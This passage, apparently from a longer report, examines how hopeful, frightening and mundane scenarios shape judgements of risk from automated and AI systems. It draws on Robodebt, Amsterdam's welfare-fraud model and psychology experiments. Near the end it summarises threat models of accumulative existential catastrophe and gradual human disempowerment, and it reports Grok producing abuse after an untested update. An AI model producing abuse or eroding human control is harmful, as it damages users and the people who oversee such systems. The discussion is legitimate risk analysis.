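A mundane scenario could have helped with the rest of the scheme. The commission found no sign that officials had consulted outside groups about how it would affect people, and nobody had tested the online screens on users. A story about a former student looking for payslips from a café that had closed would have exposed several problems. A sample letter with a worked example might also have made averaging harder to hide by showing ministers what the Cabinet proposal left out, although the officials who removed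 the word "averaging" would also have decided whether to attach the letter.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the tax authority used a risk-scoring system to choose which childcare benefit claims to check for fraud. Officials treated some parents who had made small mistakes as fraudsters and demanded that they repay whole years of benefit. Amnesty International found that the system flagged people without Dutch nationality more often, and that it adapted over time without meaningful human oversight, so the bias could reinforce itself. Families lost jobs and homes, and some marriages ended. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

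Both countries did this damage without advanced AI. The Dutch system learned from data but was far simpler than a modern language model. Robodebt was not technically an AI system, as the lawyer Raymond Sun remarks in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, and its central calculation was division. A team that looks for harm only in new and sophisticated products would have missed both systems.

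The two cases also call for different kinds of scenario. One person's payslips are enough to show what is wrong with averaging. A story about one Dutch mother could show how a small mistake became a ruinous debt, but only a comparison between groups could show that her nationality had made an investigation more likely.

### Amsterdam measures the bias first

Amsterdam made that comparison before deciding whether to adopt a similar tool. Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch) scored applications for social assistance on 15 characteristics and selected those an investigator should examine. An investigation could involve bank statements, an interview and a visit to the applicant's home. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find real problems in a larger share of them. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by investigative journalists at Lighthouse Reports, describes how the city spent hundreds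 of thousands of euros, hired consultants and asked welfare recipients for their views.

The city first tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. A second article, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, gives results for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
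|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treats non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but looks harsher on Dutch applicants on the last. These results are consistent, because an imperfect model generally cannot be equal on every measure when the true share of problem cases differs between groups. Someone therefore has to choose which kind of unfairness matters most. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly.

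Its developers then gave some past cases more weight than others in training to counteract the bias by nationality. This mostly worked on the old applications. When the city tried the corrected model on real applicants in the summer of 2023, the bias by nationality reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men.

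Accounts of the pilot's other results differ. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly led to more investigations, which uncovered problems about as often as before. According to the city's project page on openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. This is hard to settle because the model completely replaced the caseworkers' first screening, leaving no comparison group. A better pilot would have sent a randomly chosen half of the applications through the old process.

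In March 2022, long before the pilot, the city's participation council, a panel of residents and representatives of interest groups, advised the city to stop the project. The panel objected to treating age as a sign of risk and thought the use of personal data was out of proportion to the few irregularities it would find. The developers removed some of the risk characteristics and carried on. In November 2023 an outside expert also recommended stopping, and the alderman responsible, Groot Wassink, ended the project that month because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024.

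The panel had foreseen discrimination, but only the pilot showed which groups the corrected model would be biased against. Finding this out meant that some real applicants were investigated when they should not have been. Stopping the pilot did not leave the city with a fair process, since caseworkers in the earlier trial had wrongly selected women more often than men.

### What the EU AI Act requires

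The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, requires public bodies to do some of this work in advance. It classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits.

Under Article 9, the company or public body that develops such a system must identify its known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must consider both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". These steps resemble the procedure for turning Derek's story into a test, and a mundane scenario could supply the foreseeable risks.

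Article 27 requires the public body that uses the system to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The assessment must describe how and how often the body will use the system, which groups the system may affect, how it could harm them, and how people will oversee it. It must also set out what the body will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. Lorraine's office, for example, would have to record who can enter a nought.

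The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as welfare decisions. An office should therefore check the current text of the Act for the date that applies.

These duties have gaps. The Act does not cover software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so a scheme like Robodebt would probably fall outside it. A public body must send the results of its assessment to a supervisory authority but does not need that authority's approval to go ahead. The Act encourages public bodies to involve representatives of the people affected but does not require them to.

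### Imagination or authority

In most of these cases, someone had foreseen or seen the harm but could not stop the system. Australian lawyers warned that averaging might be unlawful, and American county workers knew people whose low scores were plainly wrong. The exception is Amsterdam, where an elected official had set a condition the model had to meet and was willing to end the project when it did not.

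This comparison risks hindsight bias, because inquiries look for ignored warnings and many successful projects probably had critics too. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied a broader set of 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms, 24 of which had ended with the organisation abandoning the system. They chose well-documented cases, so 60 per cent is not a general success rate. Most of the abandoned systems had already been in use. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut disabled people's hours of home care, and nobody in the state could explain to one of them why. Removing the algorithm took three years and a court ruling.

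Robodebt's designers also seem not to have imagined someone trying to find a five-year-old payslip. A scenario can show that kind of problem with little effort, but it works as a warning only if it reaches somebody who has to respond. The Royal Commission recommended that any legal advice on whether a proposal needs a change in the law accompany the versions of the proposal that go to ministers. A government could treat scenarios the same way, by attaching the draft letter and the claimant's story to the proposal and requiring the minister to answer them in writing.

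The office in Lorraine's story could also set a rule for when to suspend the letters. Before it withheld any money, staff would ring the first 100 people the software had flagged, and if more than five of them owed nothing, the office would send no more letters until the problem was fixed. With 38 per cent of the letters wrong, the office would almost certainly have to suspend them. The power to suspend the letters should belong to someone who has no savings target to meet, and caseworkers like Imran should be able to contact that person directly.

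## How hopeful, frightening and ordinary stories change judgements of risk

A minister who reads Lorraine's letter before approving a benefits system will probably understand the harm better. The minister may also think that people often lose their benefits because of a leaving present, although the letter contains no evidence of how often this happens. Hopeful and frightening stories can also mislead people about how common something is, an effect psychologists were already measuring in the 1970s.

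### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. In the second, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ. Some students also had to explain the event they had imagined, but this made no further difference, so imagining the event seems to have been enough to change expectations.

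Carroll attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can picture it. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) reports that imagining a disease can raise or lower people's estimates of their risk, depending on how easy the disease is to imagine. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* reports a similar pattern among mock jurors, who gave more weight to the claim that a DNA match was a coincidence when they could easily imagine other people who would match.

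A story that raises someone's estimate of a risk can make the estimate more accurate or less accurate. Suppose a fault has a 10 per cent chance of occurring, and a developer who has never thought about it puts the chance at 1 per cent. Under the squared-error score, where lower is better, the developer's expected score is 0.098. If a story raises the estimate to 10 per cent, the expected score improves to 0.090. If the story is so vivid that the estimate rises to 30 per cent, the score worsens to 0.130. Stories can therefore help people who have overlooked a fault, but those people also need a check against overestimating it, such as a count of how often similar products have failed in that way.

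### Five likely steps

Adding detail to a story makes it less likely to come true, because more has to happen, but often makes it seem more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy in 1983. They had tested it at a forecasting congress in Istanbul on 115 people, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year, and typically answered 0.14 per cent. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. They typically answered 0.47 per cent, although the first group's estimate should already have included this scenario.

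Derek's story has at least five steps. The pharmacy switches his tablets, the assistant announces a substitution, he hands the box back, the software cancels the order, and nobody notices for three weeks. Suppose each step has an 80 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have. The chance of the whole sequence is then 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, but a reader who finds every step convincing could easily put it at 80 per cent.

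The same story can also make people underestimate the wider danger. Derek might miss his tablets because of a failed delivery, an expired prescription or a flat battery. If there were 12 such causes, each with an independent 3 per cent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one occurring would be 31 per cent (1 − 0.97<sup>12</sup>). An assessor who reads about only one of them may fix that one and consider the problem solved.

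Working through many scenarios does not automatically fix this. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, by Collins, describes a study from the political scientist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book, in which he asked experts about the possible break-up of Canada. When he asked only whether Quebec would leave, the experts' probabilities added up to 1, as they should. They added up to 1.58 on average after he split the outcomes into detailed scenarios involving elections, a referendum, the economy and the level of acrimony.

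The best forecasters, whom Tetlock called foxes, did worst. Foxes combined many small pieces of knowledge, while those he called hedgehogs applied one big idea to everything. The foxes' probabilities added up to 2.09. When they then had to adjust their figures to total 1, they did not return to their original judgements, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. A team that fills in a Futures Wheel and then scores each entry is doing something similar, and its most open-minded members may be the most easily misled.

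Rewording the question can reduce such errors. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 65 per cent of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When the researchers asked about 100 men instead of percentages, the error rate fell to 25 per cent, and to 11 per cent among students who also estimated how many of the men were over 55. A team could therefore ask, "Of 1,000 households like Derek's, how many will run out of tablets this year?" It should collect answers before anyone reads the story and again afterwards, to measure how much the story changed them.

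Some scenario planners prefer to leave probabilities out. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), writing for the Brookings Institution, describe replacing probabilities with creative scenarios that concentrate on impact, and find that this avoids some errors of judgement but not all. This approach is also hard for a product team to copy, because releasing the assistant implies that someone considers its faults rare enough. In Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020), Tetlock and J. Peter Scoblic say that scenarios can be too broad to be useful and forecasts too narrow. A team can use a story to find a question, then answer it without relying on the story.

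### Why ordinary stories are especially exposed

If people judge events as more probable when they can easily imagine them, mundane scenarios should gain more from this than stories about machines taking over the world, because almost anyone can picture a kettle, a box of tablets and a driver at the door. Mundane scenarios also give readers less reason to object. The weak draft of Derek's story, with its collapse on the kitchen floor, reads like a warning and prompts readers to argue, whereas the better draft reads like something that happened to a neighbour.

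The usual instruction to be "plausible" may add to the problem. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) showed 264 graduates diagrams of the forces behind Covid deaths and house prices, then asked each person for a high and a low value for the following year. Some were asked for "probable" values, others for "plausible" or "surprising" ones.

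For a typical British house, then worth about £264,000, the average gap between the high and low values was roughly £76,000 for "probable", £91,000 for "plausible" and £193,000 for "surprising". "Surprising" also produced the widest range for Covid deaths, while the results for the other two words did not differ significantly. When asked, participants said "probable" and "plausible" meant much the same thing.

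A designer who calls a scenario plausible usually means that it could happen, but readers and writers may take it to mean that it probably will. Instructions to be plausible, like those in the study of stories about personal chatbots, could therefore keep writers close to what they already expect. A team could ask each writer for a second story about a surprising failure in the same kitchen. It is uncertain whether this would produce better stories, since Derbyshire and colleagues asked for numbers rather than stories.

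The argument that mundane stories distort judgements of probability more than other stories do is an inference from these studies. Ordinary faults are often common, so someone who reads about a home camera's false alarm and concludes that such alarms happen all the time may well be right. The mistake is to be equally confident about everything that follows in the story, such as the owner muting the alerts and forgetting to turn them back on.

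### Whether frightening stories distract people

Many critics of frightening stories about AI worry more about attention than probability. The specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suggested that stories about superintelligence, though important, may distract the public from more pressing problems. A 2023 *Nature* editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar* made the same complaint and called such stories "fearmongering".

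Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi took real news headlines with their opening text and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that style would not affect the results. One group read five items about AI as a threat to humanity, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about benefits. A control group read nothing.

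The frightening headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment found no such drop. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

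This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people stop caring about biased software. It does not show how newspapers, funders or parliaments divide their time. A committee with one afternoon for AI has to choose which risks to discuss, even if its members worry about both. The experiments also had no group that read mundane stories. The immediate harms in the headlines were social problems such as job losses, which are much larger than a returned box of tablets. The ratings cannot show whether the frightening headlines made people's judgements more accurate, since nobody knows the true chance of an AI catastrophe.

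### Jonas and the bad prognosis

The philosopher Hans Jonas made the best-known case for frightening predictions in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He argued that when forecasts conflict and humanity's survival is at stake, the bad prognosis should take priority. In his view, hopeful and fearful forecasts are both uncertain, because the effects of modern technology reach further than anyone can predict. But wrongly trusting the hopeful forecast is the worse mistake, because humanity can survive without a promised improvement but cannot recover from its own destruction. Jonas thought nobody has the right to stake the existence of everyone, including people not yet born, on a favourable outcome.

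Jonas also thought that fear teaches people what they value, because they recognise an evil more easily than a good and often learn what matters to them by imagining its loss. He therefore wanted people to deliberately imagine distant disasters, which would not otherwise frighten them.

His rule does not require the bad forecast to be the more likely one, so psychological evidence that frightening stories inflate probability estimates does not refute it. The rule is also a serious challenge to mundane scenarios, which train a team to think about failures that someone can apologise for and repair.

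Foster answered such objections by saying that there will still be breakfast. A fuller reply is that Jonas limited his rule to threats to humanity's survival or basic character, and Derek's missing tablets threaten neither. A team that applied the rule to household products could release almost nothing, because someone can imagine a fatal chain of events even for a kettle. Refusing to release the assistant would also harm people who cannot get to a chemist. For products like this, the mundane scenario is more useful because it shows two things the team can change, the word "substituted" and the cancelled order.

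That reply works for grocery software. It doesn't answer Jonas where a failure could be both enormous and permanent, because whether ordinary life would continue is then in dispute.

### Three futures for Berlin

A workshop in Berlin shows how framing can shape what a group produces. In May 2026, the research cluster SCRIPTS brought together 17 people, among them a doctoral researcher, a company's head of AI and a retired IT specialist. SCRIPTS's *No miracles, no aliens! How will AI transform liberal societies by 2036?* (2026) describes how they split into three groups to invent a dystopian, a utopian and an ambivalent future. An experienced writer coached each group, and all three groups had to keep their scenarios plausible and concrete.

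The dystopian group's story began in a robot doctor's waiting room and ended at the opening of the Berlin Olympics, where the crowd watched giant screens because the city had failed to get the real Games. The audience laughed and applauded. The ambivalent group imagined pupils at one school learning with a public AI system while wealthier parents elsewhere paid for better models. The coach developed this idea into a short story, SCRIPTS's *AI Futures in Tension* (2026), in which the future a child gets depends on the child's neighbourhood.

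The utopian group probably had the hardest task. Hermann (2026) writes in *On the Possibility of Imagining Utopias* that she coached it despite doubts from earlier workshops, which had produced either clichés such as flying cars or futures that relied on unrealistically sensible people. Her group followed a teenager called Kai through an ordinary day. To make that day a good one, they first had to imagine breaking up monopolies, sharing out technology companies' profits and introducing a basic income.

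The results illustrate the three framings but cannot show which works best. Each group had different members and a different coach, nobody measured their judgements of risk before or after, and the scenario-building itself took about an hour. The ambivalent scenario was also not quite mundane. It mixed good and bad social outcomes, but the harm came from who could afford the pupils' AI systems, which may have worked perfectly.

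### Something to aim for

Hermann's group also provides the best argument for hopeful stories. A team can remove every fault on its list and still build something nobody needed. Mundane scenarios tend to treat today's surroundings as fixed. Lorraine's story leads to a better letter, a phone number and a box that accepts zero, without leading anyone to ask whether the office should search claimants' bank records at all. The utopian group started with a life they wanted for Kai, so they had to consider who owns the technology and who profits from it.

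One participant told Hermann that he had never thought so positively about the future. In *Experiencing Utopia. A Positive Approach to Design Fiction*, Dörrenbächer, Laschke and colleagues (2020) consider such thinking essential to positive social change. They object that design fiction is usually ironic, often dystopian, and leaves its audience with vague anxieties. They quote the design scholar Cameron Tonkinwise, who wanted fictions to show clearly what would be valuable about a future for many people.

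Their own method starts with feelings. Five participants completed a sentence about why they felt positive in a sustainable society before discussing what technology could make this possible. One invented the Hyperpipe, a network of pipes through which households would share their belongings. The group then acted out scenes of life with it, in which a salesperson persuaded the mayor of a small town to invest and a couple sent winter clothes to people who needed them.

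The couple soon argued about what to share. The mayor, speaking to a camera in character, reported that residents enjoyed the Hyperpipe but now rarely left their houses, and he worried that public life in the town would die. The participants sometimes had to change their utopia to keep almost everyone happy. Dörrenbächer and colleagues welcomed this because they wanted conflicting points of view.

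The Hyperpipe exercise is also the mundane school's best reply to its critics. As soon as people imagined a day with the Hyperpipe, they found a change of habit that the original vision had left out. A team can therefore start with a hopeful story to decide what is worth building, then write about an ordinary day in that future to find out what might go wrong. This answers the complaint that mundane scenarios have no goal, but only if someone has chosen the goal first.

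Stopping at the hopeful stage is risky because people's views of benefit and danger affect each other. Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, describes a survey in which 1,110 German adults and 119 AI experts rated a selection of 71 possible developments. Both groups tended to see beneficial developments as less risky. Expected benefits influenced the experts' overall verdicts about three times as strongly as expected risks did. The survey cannot prove what caused these ratings, and its data come from early 2023. Even so, a story about Kai's happy schooldays might lower a reader's estimate of the danger without giving any information about it.

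### Which stories move people

Hopeful stories do not reliably persuade people to act. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026), 1,654 American parents read about two possible climates in 2050, one after strong policies and one after weak ones. Some read a factual report, while others read AI-generated letters written as if from a stranger or from their own child in the future. The letters increased concern for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policies or donations to charity. They also made the good future seem less likely than the report did.

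That last result was exploratory. It does not show what a hopeful story would do alone, because every letter paired the good future with a bad one. The analysis also excluded parents who had not read both futures, about a third of those eligible. This left fewer parents in the letter groups than in the report group, so the groups may have differed in ways that random assignment would normally prevent.

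Frightening stories may also be poor at prompting action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best overall, and those about existential risk did worst. The researchers were looking for messages to help them mobilise the public. Their test measured only which messages people preferred, and participants did not have to take any action. In separate discussion groups, people cared about their jobs but seldom connected that concern with politics.

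The best evidence for ordinary stories comes from *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Their system uses a person's answers about work, family and daily life to begin a story about that person, who then writes the rest with suggestions from a language model. In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about a 14-month wait for a specialist's appointment, caused by cuts to medical training. In the second, with 894 people, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted the participant's day. Other participants read an expert-written story on the same issue or used the system to write about something unrelated.

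Participants felt the risk was closer after writing about their own lives than after reading the expert's story, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. The effect on policy attitudes varied much more. Compared with reading the expert's story, writing raised support for satellite security by 0.54 standard deviations but support for science funding by only 0.16, and support for science funding did not differ significantly from that after unrelated writing. Attitudes to science funding changed mainly among participants who knew little about it.

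This is evidence that stories can influence judgements of risk, but it is also a warning to risk assessors, because the invented appointment gave participants no information about how many patients would face such a delay. Lorraine's letter could sway a minister who knows little about benefits software just as easily whether her case was one in ten or one in a million.

### An experiment that would compare the three

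No one appears to have published an experiment that compares hopeful, frightening and mundane stories about the same AI product and checks readers' judgements against what happened. *Behavioral science of voting in hypothetical utopia and dystopia scenarios* gave 1,109 Finnish adults one wonderful and one terrible future, but it studied voting and had no ordinary future. The experiment on science funding comes closer, because the expert's story was a hopeful one about a girl whose cancer was cured. However, the participants who wrote about a delayed appointment also wrote about themselves, so framing was only one of several differences between the stories.

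A better experiment would start with about ten products that are nearly ready for release, such as a household assistant, a scribe and a benefits checker. Researchers would list the basic facts and known faults of each one. Three writers would turn that list into hopeful, frightening and mundane stories of equal length, so that one unusually good writer could not decide the result. Assessors would be randomly assigned to read one of the three kinds of story, the plain list or a product description that mentions no faults. The list contains the same information as the stories, so if readers of the mundane stories did no better than readers of the list, the storytelling would have added work without improving their judgements.

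Before and after reading, each assessor would list possible harms and estimate the chance of 50 specific events in the first year. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses a similar before-and-after survey, with a set of "Doomsday" articles to check that one reading session can shift opinions at all. The assessors would also propose changes to each product. Engineers who did not know which story each assessor had read would then judge whether a team could carry out those changes.

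A year after release, the researchers would count how many of the harms that occurred were on each assessor's list, count the false alarms, and score the probabilities. By the 16/*d*² rule, detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups takes about 178 people per group, or 890 for all five groups. Measuring influence would need a second stage, in which companies attach a randomly chosen version to real release proposals and record any delays or changed requirements.

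Such a trial could settle which framing works best for harms that appear within a year. Until someone runs it, most of the comparison rests on argument. In the table, "measured" means a study tested something close to the claim, and "argued" means the claim rests on reasoning or single cases.

| Framing | Coverage of harms | Accuracy of probabilities | Use in design decisions | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
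| Hopeful | Argued: reveals missing social conditions, hides faults | Measured: imagining a win made it seem likelier (Carroll). Accuracy untested | Argued: gives a team a goal | Measured: no effect on policy support or donations when paired with a bad future (Powdthavee and colleagues) |
| Frightening | Argued: includes extreme harms, misses small ones | Measured: AI seemed more capable of catastrophe (Hoes and Gilardi). Accuracy untested | Argued: can justify stopping, seldom shows what to change | Measured: existential messages motivated people least (Trippenbach and colleagues) |
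| Mundane | Argued: finds everyday faults and changed habits, misses extremes | Argued: familiar details inflate the chance of a whole story | Argued: points to wording, settings and thresholds | Measured: personal stories clearly changed attitudes on one of two policies (Ashkinaze and colleagues) |

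## Rare and extreme outcomes that everyday scenarios miss

The stories about Derek, Neil, Yvonne and Lorraine each follow one person, who ends up inconvenienced, poorer or in pain, but alive. The usual rules for writing mundane scenarios favor endings like these over catastrophes.

### Why the method misses them

Most instructions ask writers for plausible scenarios, which many people take to mean "probable" ones. Suppose one failure in 100,000 is a disaster, and 1,000 writers each describe an actual failure picked at random. The chance that at least one of them describes a disaster is about 1 per cent. Writers who look for a typical failure are even less likely to describe one.

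Short time horizons also make scenarios more likely to miss rare events. An event with a 0.5 per cent chance of happening each year has a 2.5 per cent chance of happening within five years, but a 22 per cent chance within fifty. Fröhling and colleagues cite a review of futures research in computing which found that horizons of 10 to 50 years are rare and that researchers seldom examine effects that cascade from one part of society to another. They also cite psychological research suggesting that people think about distant and uncertain events in abstract terms, which makes it harder to see how one failure leads to the next. This may partly explain why people in their own study listed a narrow range of risks. A concrete story would make an extreme event less abstract, but only if someone chose to write about one.

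A story about one household also makes failures look independent of each other. Suppose a million homes use an assistant to control their heating, and each has a 1 per cent chance of losing heat by mistake for one night during a 100-night winter. About 10,000 homes lose heat over the winter, or 100 a night. If engineers can visit 400 homes a day, everyone gets help the next day. But if one faulty update turns off the heating in 10,000 homes on the same night, the last household waits 25 days, even though the number of errors is the same. Its neighbours may have no heating either.

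Averages can hide an even bigger difference. Suppose faults turn off the heating in an average of 10,000 of a company's million homes each winter. If the faults are independent, the number of cold homes will nearly always be between 9,800 and 10,200. A 1 per cent chance each winter that an update turns off the heating in all million homes gives the same average, but in 99 winters out of 100 nothing happens and the company's record looks perfect. A scenario about one cold family would read the same in both cases.

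Real updates have spread faults like this. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* describes how Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and produced abuse for hours after an untested update. Faults can also spread between companies that share a supplier. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn that when many applications rely on one model, an attacker can exploit the same weakness in all of them. They cite the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s as a precedent.

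### Foster's reply, tested on Derek

Critics could say that Foster's approach assumes the future will resemble today. His answer was that there will still be breakfast. In his Core77 essay, he also conceded that an upheaval might leave everyday life "strained or broken", but argued that designers who pay attention to everyday life may be better prepared for the larger issues.

He is right that ordinary life continues through most disasters. During the Covid lockdowns, people still made breakfast and ran out of pills. His reply fails only for the disasters that worried Jonas, which are those that kill everyone or permanently end life as people know it.

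To test the claim about preparation, suppose Derek's story took place during a week-long power cut. The list of his medicines is on a kitchen screen that no longer works, he knows the tablets only by their box, and Karen can't ring him. A team that wrote this version would soon think of keeping the list and the pharmacy's number on paper. Foster's method can therefore help people cope with a disaster if somebody chooses that disaster as the setting. It would not show the team how likely a power cut is or how to prevent one.

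### Two risks that each cost £1 million

Risk assessors often compare dangers by expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its cost. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) gives the example of a 1 per cent chance of wrong medical advice with an average claim of $500,000, for an expected cost of $5,000 per consultation.

Measured by expected loss, a small fault and a catastrophe can look equally serious. If 2 per cent of a million users each lose £50, the total loss is £1 million. A one-in-a-million chance of losing £1 trillion also has an expected loss of £1 million. The table shows how the comparison changes if the catastrophe is ten times less or more likely.

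| Risk | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Common fault | 2% × 1,000,000 users × £50 | £1 million |
| Catastrophe, one chance in 10 million | 0.0000001 × £1 trillion | £100,000 |
| Catastrophe, one chance in a million | 0.000001 × £1 trillion | £1 million |
| Catastrophe, one chance in 100,000 | 0.00001 × £1 trillion | £10 million |

A team can measure how common the small fault is. If 60 of 3,000 test runs fail, the true rate is probably between 1.5 and 2.5 per cent, which puts the loss between £750,000 and £1.25 million. The probability of the catastrophe is much harder to estimate. By the rule of three, the team would need about three million trials without a catastrophe to show that the probability is below one in a million.

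Narayanan and Kapoor think that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe have no sound basis. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. AI catastrophes have no comparable record or precise model, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. A tenfold difference is enough to change which risk in the table looks worse. Scenarios, whether mundane or frightening, do not provide the missing probabilities.

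The calculation also depends on who bears the loss. A company worth £10 billion cannot lose more than that, so a one-in-a-million catastrophe has an expected cost to its owners of only £10,000. If the company has to refund the £50 losses, the fault that causes them has an expected cost to the company 100 times higher than the catastrophe's, although the expected cost to society is the same for both.

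Averages are also a poor guide when a loss is irreversible. Suppose an investment grows by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing everything for good. After 100 years, the average investor has about 5,000 times the original stake. But 63 per cent of investors have nothing (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>), and the average is high only because the rest are so rich. Someone who can invest only once should care more about the 63 per cent chance of ruin than about the average. Humanity is in the same position when its survival is at risk, because no other civilisation's gains can make up for its loss.

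### Catastrophes that build up from smaller harms

Kasirzadeh argues that some existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, could develop gradually. Most discussions of existential risk describe a "decisive" event, in which an AI system far more capable than people suddenly causes a disaster. In what she calls the accumulative version, many smaller disruptions weaken society until one more event causes a collapse. Everyday scenarios would have a larger role in assessing risks that develop this way.

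Her example is set in 2040, when homes have internet-connected mirrors and refrigerators. Criminals use the devices to steal identities, and networks of hijacked devices later attack power grids. Faked media destroy public trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The collapse begins when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust each other fail to coordinate a response.

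On this account, a team has reason to report a small security fault in a refrigerator even if the fault does each owner little harm. Kasirzadeh wants separate bodies to monitor each sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI. Mundane scenarios could suggest what those bodies should look for.

But most of her "smaller" disruptions are already enormous, and her story depends on a trigger that no scenario about one household would include. She also considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor share her concern about gradual harm but think it unlikely to be existential, and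 they note that her account still relies heavily on attackers.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe that could happen without an attacker or an AI system seeking power. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people to work, spend and pay taxes. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of national income for over a century. If AI took over most of this work, companies and governments would have less reason to look after people. Firms that kept humans in charge would lose business to those that did not. The winners could use their money to influence laws and culture, and people might eventually lose the power to change any of this.

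All of it could happen while every AI system did what its user asked, so a count of malfunctions would not reveal it. Mundane scenarios about habit change and dependence come closer to showing it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how common and deep people's relationships with AI are, what share of major company decisions AI makes, and how complex legislation is. Neil's evenings with Hattie and Imran's inability to enter a nought are small examples of what such measures would have to capture.

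Each step towards human disempowerment could look like an improvement. Few readers would worry about a woman in 2045 whose benefits always arrive on time from a system that nobody at the office understands. To show the loss of control, a writer would have to return to the same household every ten years and record which decisions its members could still make, refuse or appeal against.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both accounts for depicting a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. In his view, they include feedback that worsens the danger but none that slows it. He points out that people act on their expectations, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. Conflict over AI could therefore change its course before the technology itself does.

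Everyday stories can show such resistance on a small scale. Lorraine's colleagues start bringing cash, which keeps their collections out of the bank records. Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance, but they expect competition to displace people who resist. Jedlička's historical examples show that people can redirect a technology, but not whether they will succeed with AI.

### If AI is a normal technology

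Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI supports mundane scenarios more directly. They expect AI to change the world gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. If it does, they argue, discrimination, job losses and the erosion of trust matter far more than the possibility that an AI system will catastrophically pursue the wrong goal. They also expect organisations to give AI consequential work only after it has proved reliable at less important tasks. Scenarios about those tasks could then give early warning of worse failures.

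*AI as Normal Technology* does not use "normal" to mean "mundane or predictable", as a comment in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* points out. A later essay by the same writers, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds that slow adoption does not protect anyone from misuse, because an attacker need not wait for an organisation to change how it works. Scenarios that include only customers and staff will miss this risk.

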